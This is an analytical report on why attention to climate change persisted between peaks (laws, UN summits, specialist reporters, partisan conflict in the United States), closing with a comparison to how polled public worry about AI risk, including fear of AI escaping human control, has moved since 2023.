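Climate change stayed on the agenda between peaks partly because laws take years to draft. Many of those passed from 2009 to 2013 presumably began in the years when ministries took up the subject. If so, the bigger peak in attention from 2019 to 2021 should have produced a second wave of laws a few years later.

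The location of the laws also matters. China and Mexico led on climate legislation in 2013, but MeCCO has no Mandarin sources, so we can't tell from its figures whether Chinese attention was low. South Korea passed a framework law in 2010 and Mexico in 2012, while the US Senate was giving up on its own bill.

Many of these laws were not mainly about the climate. More than half contain provisions on energy supply, and over 40% deal with saving energy. A finance minister can vote for better insulation because imported gas is expensive, even when the public is paying little attention to climate change.

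Some climate laws were also repealed during the slump, including Canada's Kyoto Implementation Act in 2012 and Australia's Clean Energy Act in 2014. The database keeps only the latest version of a law, so it misses some earlier activity and somewhat overstates the recent share of the total. Counting laws also gives a vague strategy the same weight as a carbon tax.

### Do old laws still cut emissions?

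A climate law that stays in force when public attention falls matters only if it keeps working. Eskander and Fankhauser tested whether such laws do, using data on 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. They counted each country's laws from the previous three years separately from its older ones, and estimated how each group affected carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP, allowing for income, the business cycle, the weather, the rule of law and any permanent differences between countries.

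Each law was associated with emissions about 0.8% lower in its first three years and about 1.8% lower after that, by which time the publicity around a new law has usually faded. Acts of parliament accounted for nearly all of the effect. An act more than three years old lowered emissions by about 2.5%, whereas the effect of an executive order was too small to distinguish from zero. Each law reduced emissions far more in countries with a strong rule of law than in countries without one.

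A country that elects a greener government may pass climate laws and also cut emissions in many other ways, such as refusing permits for coal plants. The method would count all of those cuts as effects of the laws, so the estimates are better read as the effect of a period of serious climate policy than of the laws alone.

Even on these figures, the laws offset only about a third of the growth in global emissions between 1999 and 2016. Emissions in 2016 were 5.9 billion tonnes lower than they would have been without the laws, a difference larger than the United States' emissions that year. Emissions levelled off in rich countries but kept climbing elsewhere. Nearly 30 years after Hansen's testimony, climate change had a UN convention, a yearly summit and a law in every country. Their durability kept the issue alive, but the world was still emitting more each year than in 1988.

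### Specialist reporters

Reporters who cover the climate full time write about it even in weeks when nothing dramatic happens. In January 2013 the five leading American papers had about a dozen environment reporters left, according to the headline of an Inside Climate News story listed by MeCCO. The *Washington Post* laid off 14 climate journalists in 2026.

Climate change stayed on the agenda between peaks partly because of management decisions at news organizations. The *New York Times*, the Associated Press and the *Post* all made a deliberate effort to expand their coverage, according to ReportEarth's *What climate journalism means heading into a 1.5 C world* (2025). Chris Mooney, who wrote it, worked at the *Post* for nearly ten years, so he was well placed to know but also had some reason to think the expansion mattered. He adds that the issue had become more prominent in general,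 so reporters on other subjects mentioned it more often.

The *New York Times* provides a rough test of whether a dedicated desk helps sustain coverage. It closed its environment desk in January 2013 and later its environmental blog. That year The Daily Climate, a news site that archived climate stories from around the world, collected about 24,000 of them, 30% more than in 2012 and the first rise since 2009. Coverage rose at major outlets worldwide but fell at the *New York Times*, which Grist names as the notable exception.

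The comparison covers only one newspaper in one year, and editors who close a desk may already have lost interest in its subject. The archive is also not entirely reliable for the *Times*, since it did not show a rise in the paper's coverage the previous year that two other databases showed. Still, the result is in the expected direction, and studies of the other mechanisms rarely have even this limited a control group.

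### Campaigners and companies

Campaign groups do much of their work when few people are paying attention. Climate Action Network, an alliance of more than 2,500 organisations, has held daily press briefings at UN climate talks for three decades, according to Euronews (2026). The briefings are especially useful to reporters from poorer countries who can't afford to attend or can't get a visa. At the June 2026 talks in Bonn, the network received only five press conference slots for the whole meeting.

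Schäfer and colleagues found a link between campaign groups' press releases and news coverage, but either could have caused the other. The British Act is better evidence of what campaigners can achieve, because Friends of the Earth already had a specific law to propose when public attention rose. No study seems to have measured whether coverage between peaks is higher where campaign groups are stronger.

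In Britain, those who stand to gain from climate policy have a mixed record of defending it. Companies that profit from it should be its most reliable defenders, since a wind farm needs customers every year, and business leaders did object when Badenoch promised repeal. Offshore wind has also brought visible jobs to the Humber estuary. But Lockwood points out that most climate policy changes existing jobs rather than creating new ones. He adds that trade unions are lukewarm because the new jobs are often less unionised and have worse conditions than those on oil rigs. Households are also still paying for the subsidies of the 2000s and 2010s through their electricity bills, while gas often sets the price of power. Voters who would save money from a policy may defend it, but many of them can't currently see the saving.

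### Does bad weather keep the issue alive?

Floods, fires and storms come back every year, whatever politicians are doing, but researchers have found that they draw attention to climate change only locally and unreliably.

Newspapers have become more willing to link storms to climate change. *Transitions in climate and energy discourse between Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy* (Cody, Stephens and colleagues, 2015) used software to find the main topics in coverage of the two hurricanes. Climate change was not a main topic after Katrina in 2005, when articles about energy were about prices, but it was prominent after Sandy in 2012. People in the path of a storm also talk about climate change more. *Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter* (Torricelli, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2023) examined 65 million posts about 18 major hurricanes and found that references to climate change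 rose by 80% on average in the areas hit, and by up to 200% after the largest storms.

Lee and colleagues, however, found that hurricane landfalls in the United States had no effect on the amount of climate coverage in national outlets, either early or late in the period. These findings can all be true, since someone in New Jersey with a flooded basement may post about the climate for a week, and a hurricane story may now include a paragraph on warming, without much change in the total amount of national coverage.

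In 2012, a severe American drought, record melting of Arctic ice and Hurricane Sandy produced at best a small recovery in climate coverage. SEJ's *Climate Coverage, Dominated By Weird Weather, Falls Further in 2012* reports that worldwide coverage in The Daily Climate's archive fell by another 2.4%. Other databases give different results. Climate Central describes a count of the four largest American dailies that found about 10% more climate stories than in 2011, though still fewer than in 2010.

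Saunders and colleagues found that British newspapers responded more strongly to new events when they were already covering climate change heavily. During a peak, editors are already looking for climate stories, so they may connect a heatwave to climate change. During a trough, they may report the same heatwave only as weather. If that is right, extreme weather makes peaks higher but does little to raise coverage between them.

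### The American reversals

Since January 2025 the United States has shown that much of this can be undone. Donald Trump announced the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in his first month back in office. His administration stopped publishing some climate data and dismissed many federal climate and weather staff, though it later rehired some. In June 2025 American negotiators stayed away from the Bonn climate talks for the first time in nearly 30 years, according to Devex's *The US is a no-show at Bonn climate negotiations*. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention and the IPCC. The next month the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for most federal limits on them.

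Some of these commitments had rested on a president's signature, so another president could cancel them. The 2022 climate law had been passed by Congress, and its incentives for companies to build and buy clean technology should have given it the kind of wealthy defenders that Lockwood found missing in Britain. Three years later Congress had repealed most of it, Grist reports. This counts against the theory that subsidies create their own defenders, although the beneficiaries had not had long to get established, and a law that had been paying out for 15 years might have been harder to repeal.

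Public worry has held up better than the institutions have, which is the opposite of what Downs expected. In March 2026, Americans were almost as worried about climate change as they had ever been, while their government was leaving the UN climate convention.

### Which explanations hold up best?

The evidence is strongest for the UN summits. Researchers have measured their effect in several countries and with different methods, and the coverage can't have caused the meetings. The evidence is next strongest for laws and agencies, which outlasted the attention that produced them in Britain and in most of the other countries in the database. However, the size of their effect on emissions is uncertain, and a determined government can repeal them. Specialist reporters plausibly helped too, but the evidence comes from only a few newsrooms. Researchers have studied extreme weather far more, and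 the results mostly suggest that it did not sustain attention between peaks. There is little direct evidence either way for campaign groups. For profitable industries, the largest test so far gave a discouraging result.

That order changes if the question is why attention between peaks rose in the late 2010s. The COPs had been meeting for two decades by then, and the growth in new laws was slowing. Of the six mechanisms, the hiring of climate reporters fits the timing best, though newspapers have since reversed much of it. But worry rose before the hiring, so the hiring can't explain that rise. The other big change of those years was political. Trump's first term began in 2017, and the two American parties were further apart on climate than ever.

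## Did party conflict sustain the issue or hold it back?

In March 2026, 6% of Republicans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about global warming, the lowest share Gallup has recorded for them. A majority of Democrats worried a great deal, according to UPI's *Gallup poll* (2026). This partisan gap hardly existed in 1990 and is now among the widest on any American issue.

### How the parties came apart

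Politicians from both parties took up global warming in 1988, among them Senator Wirth and George H. W. Bush. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they worried about the same six environmental problems. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans gave virtually the same answers. Members of Congress had long voted along party lines on environmental bills, but their supporters took years to divide in the same way.

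Guber added up each person's answers into a score from 0 to 18, where 18 meant worrying a great deal about all six problems. She then estimated how much scores differed by politics among people of the same age, education, income, race and gender. In 1990 a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican. The difference was about 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. By then the parties were further apart on global warming than on any other national problem in the poll, including health care and illegal immigration.

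The table also includes Pew Research Center figures from *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. It also lets people answer that they are not sure why the Earth is warming, which helps explain why its figures on human causes are lower than Gallup's.

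| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 1998 | 46% | 47% | 1 | Guber |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 | Guber |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | Gallup |
| Humans are the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 | Gallup |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 | Gallup |
| Worry a great deal | 2009–2016 average | 49% | 15% | 34 | Gallup |
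| | Average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 | Gallup |
| Mostly human activity | 2016 | 66% | 20% | 46 | Kennedy and Pula |
| | 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 | Kennedy and Pula |
| A very big problem for the country | 2026 | 63% | 14% | 49 | Kennedy and Pula |

Between 1998 and 2008, the gap between the parties widened mostly because Democrats became more convinced that warming had begun, although people often describe it as Republicans turning against the science. The share of Democrats who thought warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the share of Republicans fell by 6. Since 2016, Pew has found no real change in Republican views of what causes warming.

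The 6% figure is imprecise because a poll of 1,000 adults includes only a few hundred Republicans, but it fits the trend. In the same poll, 38% of Republicans worried a great deal about polluted drinking water, so they are not indifferent to the environment in general.

The gap between the parties on climate change would probably have widened somewhat whatever anyone said about the issue. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* (2023) found that the parties had also moved apart on abortion, immigration, education and taxes over 20 years. But polarisation was not automatic, since both parties became more supportive of same-sex marriage and the gap between them stayed about the same.

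### The Kyoto debate of 1997

The party gap on global warming began to open during the debate over the Kyoto Protocol. President Bill Clinton's administration started a campaign for the treaty on 6 October 1997 with a televised White House conference. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports two telephone surveys designed to measure the debate's effect on public opinion. The researchers interviewed 688 adults in the three weeks before the campaign and a fresh sample of 725 between late December and mid-February.

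The campaign got people's attention. The share who remembered seeing a television story about global warming in the previous four months rose from 38% to 50%. Most of the coverage also supported Clinton's case. Between October and December, 79% of television stories included someone who said that global warming was real, and only 8% included someone who doubted it. (Boykoff and Boykoff's much higher figure for "balanced" newspaper articles was about what caused the warming, not whether it was happening.) Yet the share of Americans who expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious national problem was 33% before the debate and 32% after it.

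The national averages hid a growing gap between the parties. Among strong Democrats, the share who thought the world had been warming rose from 73% to 87%. Among strong Republicans it barely changed, from 68% to 69%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 18. The gap on whether the world would get warmer in future grew from 9 points to 22, mostly because the share of strong Republicans who expected warming fell from 66% to 55%.

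Strong partisans were only part of each sample, and the researchers did not interview the same people twice, so any of these figures could be off by several points. But the gap also grew on two policy questions, about limiting air pollution from American businesses and from countries that receive American aid, and it is unlikely that all four gaps grew by chance.

This is an early case in which more attention divided the public. Krosnick and his co-authors think people took their cues from the politicians they trusted. In 1997, many leading Republicans opposed Clinton and Al Gore on climate change.

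### The campaign against the science

In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, McCright and Dunlap (2000) argue that organised conservatives saw a binding climate treaty as a threat to free markets, economic growth and national sovereignty. Environmental groups had made global warming a public issue, so conservative think tanks set out to persuade people that it was not a problem.

To test this, McCright and Dunlap listed the most influential conservative think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and searched their websites for documents about global warming from 1990 to 1997. They obtained 224 documents from 14 organisations. They read 50 of them to draw up a list of arguments, then recorded which arguments each of the 224 made:

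- 71% argued that the evidence for global warming was weak or wrong.
- 62% argued that policies against it would do more harm than good, usually to the economy.
- 13% argued that warming would be beneficial, for example through lower heating bills and fewer deaths from cold.

The think tanks published 27 of these documents between 1990 and 1995, 31 in 1996 and 166 in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference. Most of the early ones were books or long policy studies. In 1996 and 1997, 45% were press releases or opinion pieces, which are much easier to get into a newspaper.

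Part of this surge may come from the search method. McCright and Dunlap searched online in 1998, and a press release from 1992 was less likely to be there than one from autumn 1997 because few organisations had websites in the early 1990s. But it is plausible that the campaign grew as a treaty approached, and opponents were also buying television advertisements that autumn.

Industry paid for some of the material. The Western Fuels Association, a coal supplier, funded *World Climate Report*, a magazine edited by the sceptic Patrick Michaels. The magazine supplied 6% of the documents. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, paid for a speech by another sceptical scientist, Richard Lindzen, that Cato reprinted. The American Institute of Physics also describes corporations and conservatives spending large sums to spread doubt. But McCright and Dunlap chose their think tanks partly because conservative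 foundations funded them, so their study is better evidence of a conservative campaign than of an industry one.

The bigger limitation is that they counted only what the think tanks published. This shows that the think tanks were supplying doubt, but not how many voters came across it or changed their minds because of it.

### Republican reaction to Democrats

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think the public heard rather little from that campaign. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, they argue that Republican voters were also reacting against prominent Democrats who called for action. Cues from politicians usually attract their own party's supporters, but these also pushed Republicans, who disliked the politicians giving them, toward the opposite view.

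*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into an index of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. It used software to measure the messages from each party's politicians in the news. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with these messages, especially those from Democrats.

An association over time doesn't establish cause. Democrats probably talk most about the climate when they have a bill to pass, which is also when Republicans attack it hardest. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The researchers decided who saw which message, so participants' opinions couldn't have caused the messages. Merkley and Stecula conclude that reaction against the other party affects opinion.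 But people on that site are not a cross-section of the country, and reading one message is very different from watching the news for years.

*Framing Climate Change* (Stecula and Merkley, 2019) raises a problem for the campaign account. It examined coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and the Associated Press from 1988 to 2014. Emphasis on scientific uncertainty and on the economic harm of climate policy declined, although Republicans became more sceptical over the same period. If the think tanks were persuading people, they were not doing it mainly through these outlets.

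They could have done it through others. The study left out Fox News and talk radio, and *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* points out that people choose media that suit their politics. George Marshall, founder of the British charity Climate Outreach, made a related objection in the Breakthrough debate. He accepted that oil companies and think tanks may not have caused denial on their own, but thought they had created the conditions for it. He added that a confident speaker with a good story is usually more persuasive than a nervous scientist.

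The two accounts are fairly easy to combine. A Republican who distrusted Al Gore still needed a reason to think he was wrong, and the think tanks had been supplying reasons since the early 1990s. The accounts differ on what would have happened if prominent Democrats had been quieter. On Merkley and Stecula's account, fewer Republicans would have become sceptics, while on McCright and Dunlap's, the organised opposition would have found an audience anyway.

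Both accounts assume that conservatives learned their doubts from politics, and there is good evidence for this. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. The amount of political news conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of whether they doubted climate change but had no influence on their views of evolution, a difference that a general distrust of scientists would not produce.

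Guber found something similar in the 2010 poll. Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried more than other Democrats, and Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. This is discouraging for campaigners who assume that people will become concerned once they know more.

A working paper by the econometrician Jan Magnus finds that social pressure shapes American opinion on climate change much more than the media do. In one simulated scenario, where Republicans control all the media and only right-wing news is available, concern in Democratic counties rises very slightly. A model can't prove that this would happen, but the result fits the idea that people resist messages from the other side.

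### Did Democrats keep the issue alive?

The best argument that party conflict sustained the issue is that it led the supporters of one large party to want action on climate change. The average share of Democrats who worry a great deal has been 20 points higher since 2017 than it was in 2009–2016, more than offsetting the decline among Republicans. Democrats also demand more when they are out of power. Kennedy and Pula report that 80% of Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change in 2023, under Biden, and 87% thought so in 2026, under Trump.

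The Kyoto debate had a similar benefit. The share of Americans who called global warming extremely important to them personally rose from 9% to 11%, an increase of more than five million people. These people sustain campaign groups. In the first survey, 25% of them had recently given money to an organisation concerned with global warming or air pollution, compared with 7% of everyone else. So although the debate split the public, it also enlarged the group most likely to press politicians between peaks in public attention.

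But party loyalty can't explain all of the rise in worry. Among independents, the average share who worry a great deal rose by 16 points, nearly as much as among Democrats. Some independents lean towards the Democrats, but others were presumably responding to the weather, the news or Trump.

The voting data are less encouraging. In March 2026, Change Research (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters how important it was for the federal government to act on climate change. Among Democrats, 86% said it was extremely or very important, compared with 10% of Republicans. But when voters in the Yale survey had to choose a single issue, only 1% picked global warming. Even if all of them were Democrats, they would make up only 2% or 3% of Democrats.

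Years of conflict did not raise the issue's priority across the country either. In January 2021, 38% of Americans told Pew that climate change should be a top priority, the same share as in January 2007 (Axios, 2021). It ranked 15th out of 19 issues and had one of the five widest partisan gaps. The most likely explanation is that gains among Democrats offset losses among Republicans.

Some of the Democrats' answers may also reflect general alarm about the government. Gallup's *Political Parties* reports that before the November 2026 elections, Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. The economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest.

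Another drawback of relying on one party is that it can stop talking about the issue. When many Democrats in Congress stopped saying "climate change" after Trump's re-election, no other large party was ready to raise it. Coverage fell while Democratic voters stayed worried, so party conflict seems to have sustained concern better than it sustained public discussion.

### What conflict did to policy

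Party conflict also made American climate policy depend on which party was in power, which is why so much of it could be undone after January 2025.

Republican voters did not all want this. In Pew's 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans supported American participation in international efforts on climate change. Among Republicans under 30, 48% said the federal government was doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. But only 10% of Republicans called federal action very important, so a Republican president risked little by ignoring the voters who wanted more.

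Party conflict was not the only obstacle, though, because Congress had done very little even when voters in both parties agreed. None of the 1988 climate bills became law, although the public was not divided by party. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against a treaty that exempted developing countries, shortly before the first Krosnick survey found strong Democrats and strong Republicans only five points apart on whether the world was warming. Biden's 2022 climate law, in contrast, passed when the parties were very far apart.

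Guber argues that this leaves campaigners with a choice between two strategies. A partisan strategy can win over voters who like a party's climate policy, but it provokes others into opposing that policy. In a bipartisan strategy, campaigners look for common ground and accept slower, smaller changes. The American record suggests that the partisan route can produce a big law, but that the law can't be relied on to last beyond the next change of government.

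### Countries with a smaller gap

Party conflict does not seem necessary to keep people interested in climate change, because attention faded no more in countries where the main parties agreed than in the United States. British newspapers gave climate change a larger share of their articles than American papers did from 2006 to 2009, when Britain's main parties agreed on the need for a climate law. Agreement did not prevent a decline, though, since German coverage also dropped after 2009.

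Agreement between the parties did help policy last, since Britain's Climate Change Act came under serious threat only when the Conservatives turned against it. Tesler compared countries and found that public doubt about global warming depends strongly on how common partisan messages about it are.

These comparisons are rough, because countries differ in their electoral systems, newspapers and energy industries as well as their party politics. A proper test would need polls that measured the partisan gap the same way in each country. Still, the comparisons suggest that party conflict held American policy back more than it helped keep the issue alive.

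A party can champion an issue without another major party disputing the science, as happened in Germany. The Greens had campaigned on the environment for decades, and the two parties that had led German governments accepted that humans were warming the planet. Even without that dispute, Germans in 2019 gave the environment a much higher priority than Americans have ever given climate change.

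## How has attention to AI risk moved so far?

MeCCO tracks how much newspapers write about global warming each month, but no established count like it exists for AI risk, and pollsters have repeated few of their questions about AI risk. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, says that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare. The record consists of a few short poll series, some search data and a list of events that were plainly big news.

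### From 2014 to the spring of 2023

The idea that machines might escape human control first got wide news coverage in 2014 and 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about that danger, in the summer of 2014. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings. Reporters could quote famous people, but there was no machine that readers could try themselves. Judgments about the size of this first wave of coverage rest mostly on impressions.

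That changed in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The peak came the following spring, with four events in eleven weeks:

- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
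- **Early May:** Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, left Google so that he could warn about the technology.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

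Google searches about the danger AI poses to human existence jumped that spring and fell back later in the year. People looked up AI ethics and copyright more often after the peak than before it, probably because interest in AI of every kind was growing. The search data therefore give little support to some critics' complaint that talk of extinction was distracting people from harm that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions.

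After the pause letter came out, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could end the human race. It found that 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 10% thought it impossible. In an earlier poll, YouGov had asked about the pause first, which might have alarmed people, and had worded the question about extinction as if AI could end humanity. The answers were almost identical, so a leading question alone doesn't explain why 46% were concerned. But AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction.

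### Worry dipped and came back

Three pollsters have each repeated a question about AI since 2023. YouGov has kept asking about extinction. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that 36% were concerned about it in the winter of 2024, down ten points from 2023, but YouGov found in 2025 that the share had risen again. Gallup (2026), with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks workers whether AI may make their jobs obsolete.

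| Question | What it measures | 2023 | Low point | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Fear of extinction | 46% | 36% (late 2024) | 43% (2025) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | Overall opinion of AI | 40% | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete, employed adults (Quinnipiac University) | Fear for one's own job | 24% | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |

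All three measures fell after 2023 and then rose. The fall in job worry is small enough to be chance, and YouGov's 2023 sample covered adult citizens rather than all adults, which may account for a little of the change in its series. But three pollsters are unlikely to have found the same pattern by chance. Extinction worry and the general verdict on AI are roughly back at their 2023 levels, and only worry about jobs is clearly higher.

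There is less evidence on news coverage in those years. AI was almost always in the news, so it was probably alarm that faded rather than interest. Governments seem to have become less alarmed too. They called their first summit on the subject, held in Britain in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit, but they called the one in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit.

The share of people who fear extinction from AI fell by more than a fifth in under two years, whereas worry about climate change has held up since 2021 even as coverage fell. Familiarity is a plausible reason, since many people had started using chatbots and nothing terrible had happened to them. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes two years of improving attitudes before the latest negative turn, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it properly.

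### The events of 2026

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would include outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

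Events like these have raised climate coverage in the past, because they involve well-known people asking for a decision and other well-known people refusing. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that President Trump opposed slowing down, citing competition with China. They also wrote that the risk of AI evading human control "has been emerging as a more pressing concern". That is probably right, but it is the judgment of two reporters who cover the subject rather than a measurement.

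The rise in worry began before the events, so they cannot have started it. Concern about extinction was already recovering in 2025, and concern about jobs had reached its new high by March 2026, four months before the employees' letter.

It is harder to say whether the events added to the worry. Three pollsters asked during 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. In January, 59% told Fox News that it was, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, 71% said so in an Economist survey by YouGov (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a figure of 64% in late September, after Amodei's first call. That survey was by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The pollsters reach people in different ways, so their figures shouldn't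 be read as a rise followed by a fall. All three polls show that most Americans want AI to go slower, and that most of them wanted this before the companies' leaders said so.

There is some evidence of a more recent increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey from 18–21 September. Nearly all the polls discussed here came before Burnham's speech and Amodei's second call, so the effect of those events on opinion is still unknown.

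### How high a priority is AI?

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% named AI. Far more named the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

AI's 35% is high for a subject that hardly featured in American elections a few years ago, but people could name as many issues as they liked, and the five figures alone add up to 337%. Climate change also got 35% on a similar question in the Yale survey, but only 1% when voters could pick just one issue. AI might fall just as far. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the matching 35% is a coincidence, but the comparison gives a rough idea of scale.

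Other surveys from that autumn had similar results. In a separate AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten registered voters wanted lower living costs to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten wanted an end to the war (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). Gallup's pre-election survey covered the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. According to EconoTimes, 30% of voters rated this extremely important, compared with 47% for Iran.

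YouGov's most-important-issue series is the strictest test of public attention because each person can give only one answer. Inflation has been the top issue for four years and reached a new high in October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). YouGov changed the format in June 2025, in the middle of the period that matters most for AI, so the series can't reliably show whether attention to AI or climate change has grown since 2023.

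### Which danger do people have in mind?

Voters might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast for different reasons, so that answer can't be taken as a measure of concern about losing control of AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was most concerned about children.

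The table sorts the more specific questions by type of danger. It includes job expectations from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and two results about technology in general, rather than AI, from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

| Danger | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | About 8 in 10 say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control | Labow |
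| Extinction caused by a technology | 41% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| Misinformation caused by technology | 84% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| Fewer jobs | 71% expect this from AI, up from 64% in 2024 | McClain and Park |
| A data centre nearby | 72% oppose one in their community, 21% support it | EconoTimes |

The first row measures what people want the government to do about loss of control, not how worried they are about it. Someone who thinks a machine takeover very unlikely can still want officials to prevent it. Respondents also rated the goals rather than ranking them, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Quinnipiac's September poll has the same limitation. In it, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, but respondents didn't have to say which dangers the standards should protect against.

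Questions about extinction come closer to measuring concern about losing control of AI. About four in ten people are concerned about extinction, roughly half the share concerned about misinformation. But these questions don't quite isolate that concern, since people could use AI to make a weapon that ends the human race even if the AI did exactly what they told it to. Some people answering YouGov's question about technology in general may not have been thinking of AI at all.

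In polls that ask about AI by name, the most common worry is about other people's jobs. Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten did, and Gallup found that nearly eight in ten did. Yet only 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs. Similarly, in polls on global warming, more people expect it to do harm in general than expect it to threaten them.

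Data centres are the newest of these concerns and may have the most political force. Ortutay and Sanders reported that they had become a prominent topic in major races by October. In an early 2026 poll described by RealClearPolling, 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest worry about AI, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year to September. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance when it gets a physical location.

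A good part of the attention that AI got in the 2026 campaign was about power bills and data centres. This might help campaigners who want action on loss of control, since opponents of a data centre and opponents of superhuman AI may both want construction to stop. But the interest might also disappear once a company promises to pay for its own electricity.

### AI and climate change in the same poll

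In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 46% of respondents said they worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres, and 44% said the same about climate change, UPI reported. The difference is within the poll's four-point margin of error.

The tie is still remarkable, because climate change had been a public issue for 38 years and AI data centres for perhaps three. But the question did not cover loss of control. Data centres were one of eight environmental problems listed, and much of the worry about them may be about water, noise and the fossil fuels that generate their electricity, in which case it overlaps with worry about the climate. Republicans also worried less about climate change than about any other problem on the list, which made it easier for worry about data centres to reach a similar national level.

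For a fair comparison, a pollster would put "AI escaping human control" and "climate change" next to each other in a list of threats, ask people how worried they are about each, and then make them choose between the two. Repeating the poll every year would cost very little.

### Is it a cycle yet?

Worry about AI rose and fell once from 2023 to about 2025, and has begun to rise again. The wave of 2014 and 2015 might have been an earlier rise and fall, but no poll in these series goes back that far. Each question has only three readings, too few to tell a repeating cycle from a single dip.

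Downs argued that interest fades as people realize what they would have to give up to solve a problem. That explanation also fits 2024 poorly, because hardly anyone had asked the public to give anything up for AI safety, and the pause letter was addressed to companies.

Parts of the record look like earlier periods of attention to climate change. The spring of 2023 resembles the summer of 1988. In both, a respected scientist gave a warning that specialists had heard before, just after the public had seen something that made it believable. In 1988 that was a drought, and in 2023 it was a computer that could hold a conversation. The years since then look more like 2000 to 2007, when the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming fell from 40% to 26% and then rose to 41%. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% and then rose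 to 39%. In both periods, concern began to recover before the events usually credited for the recovery, and warnings then came from several sources at once, including business and government.

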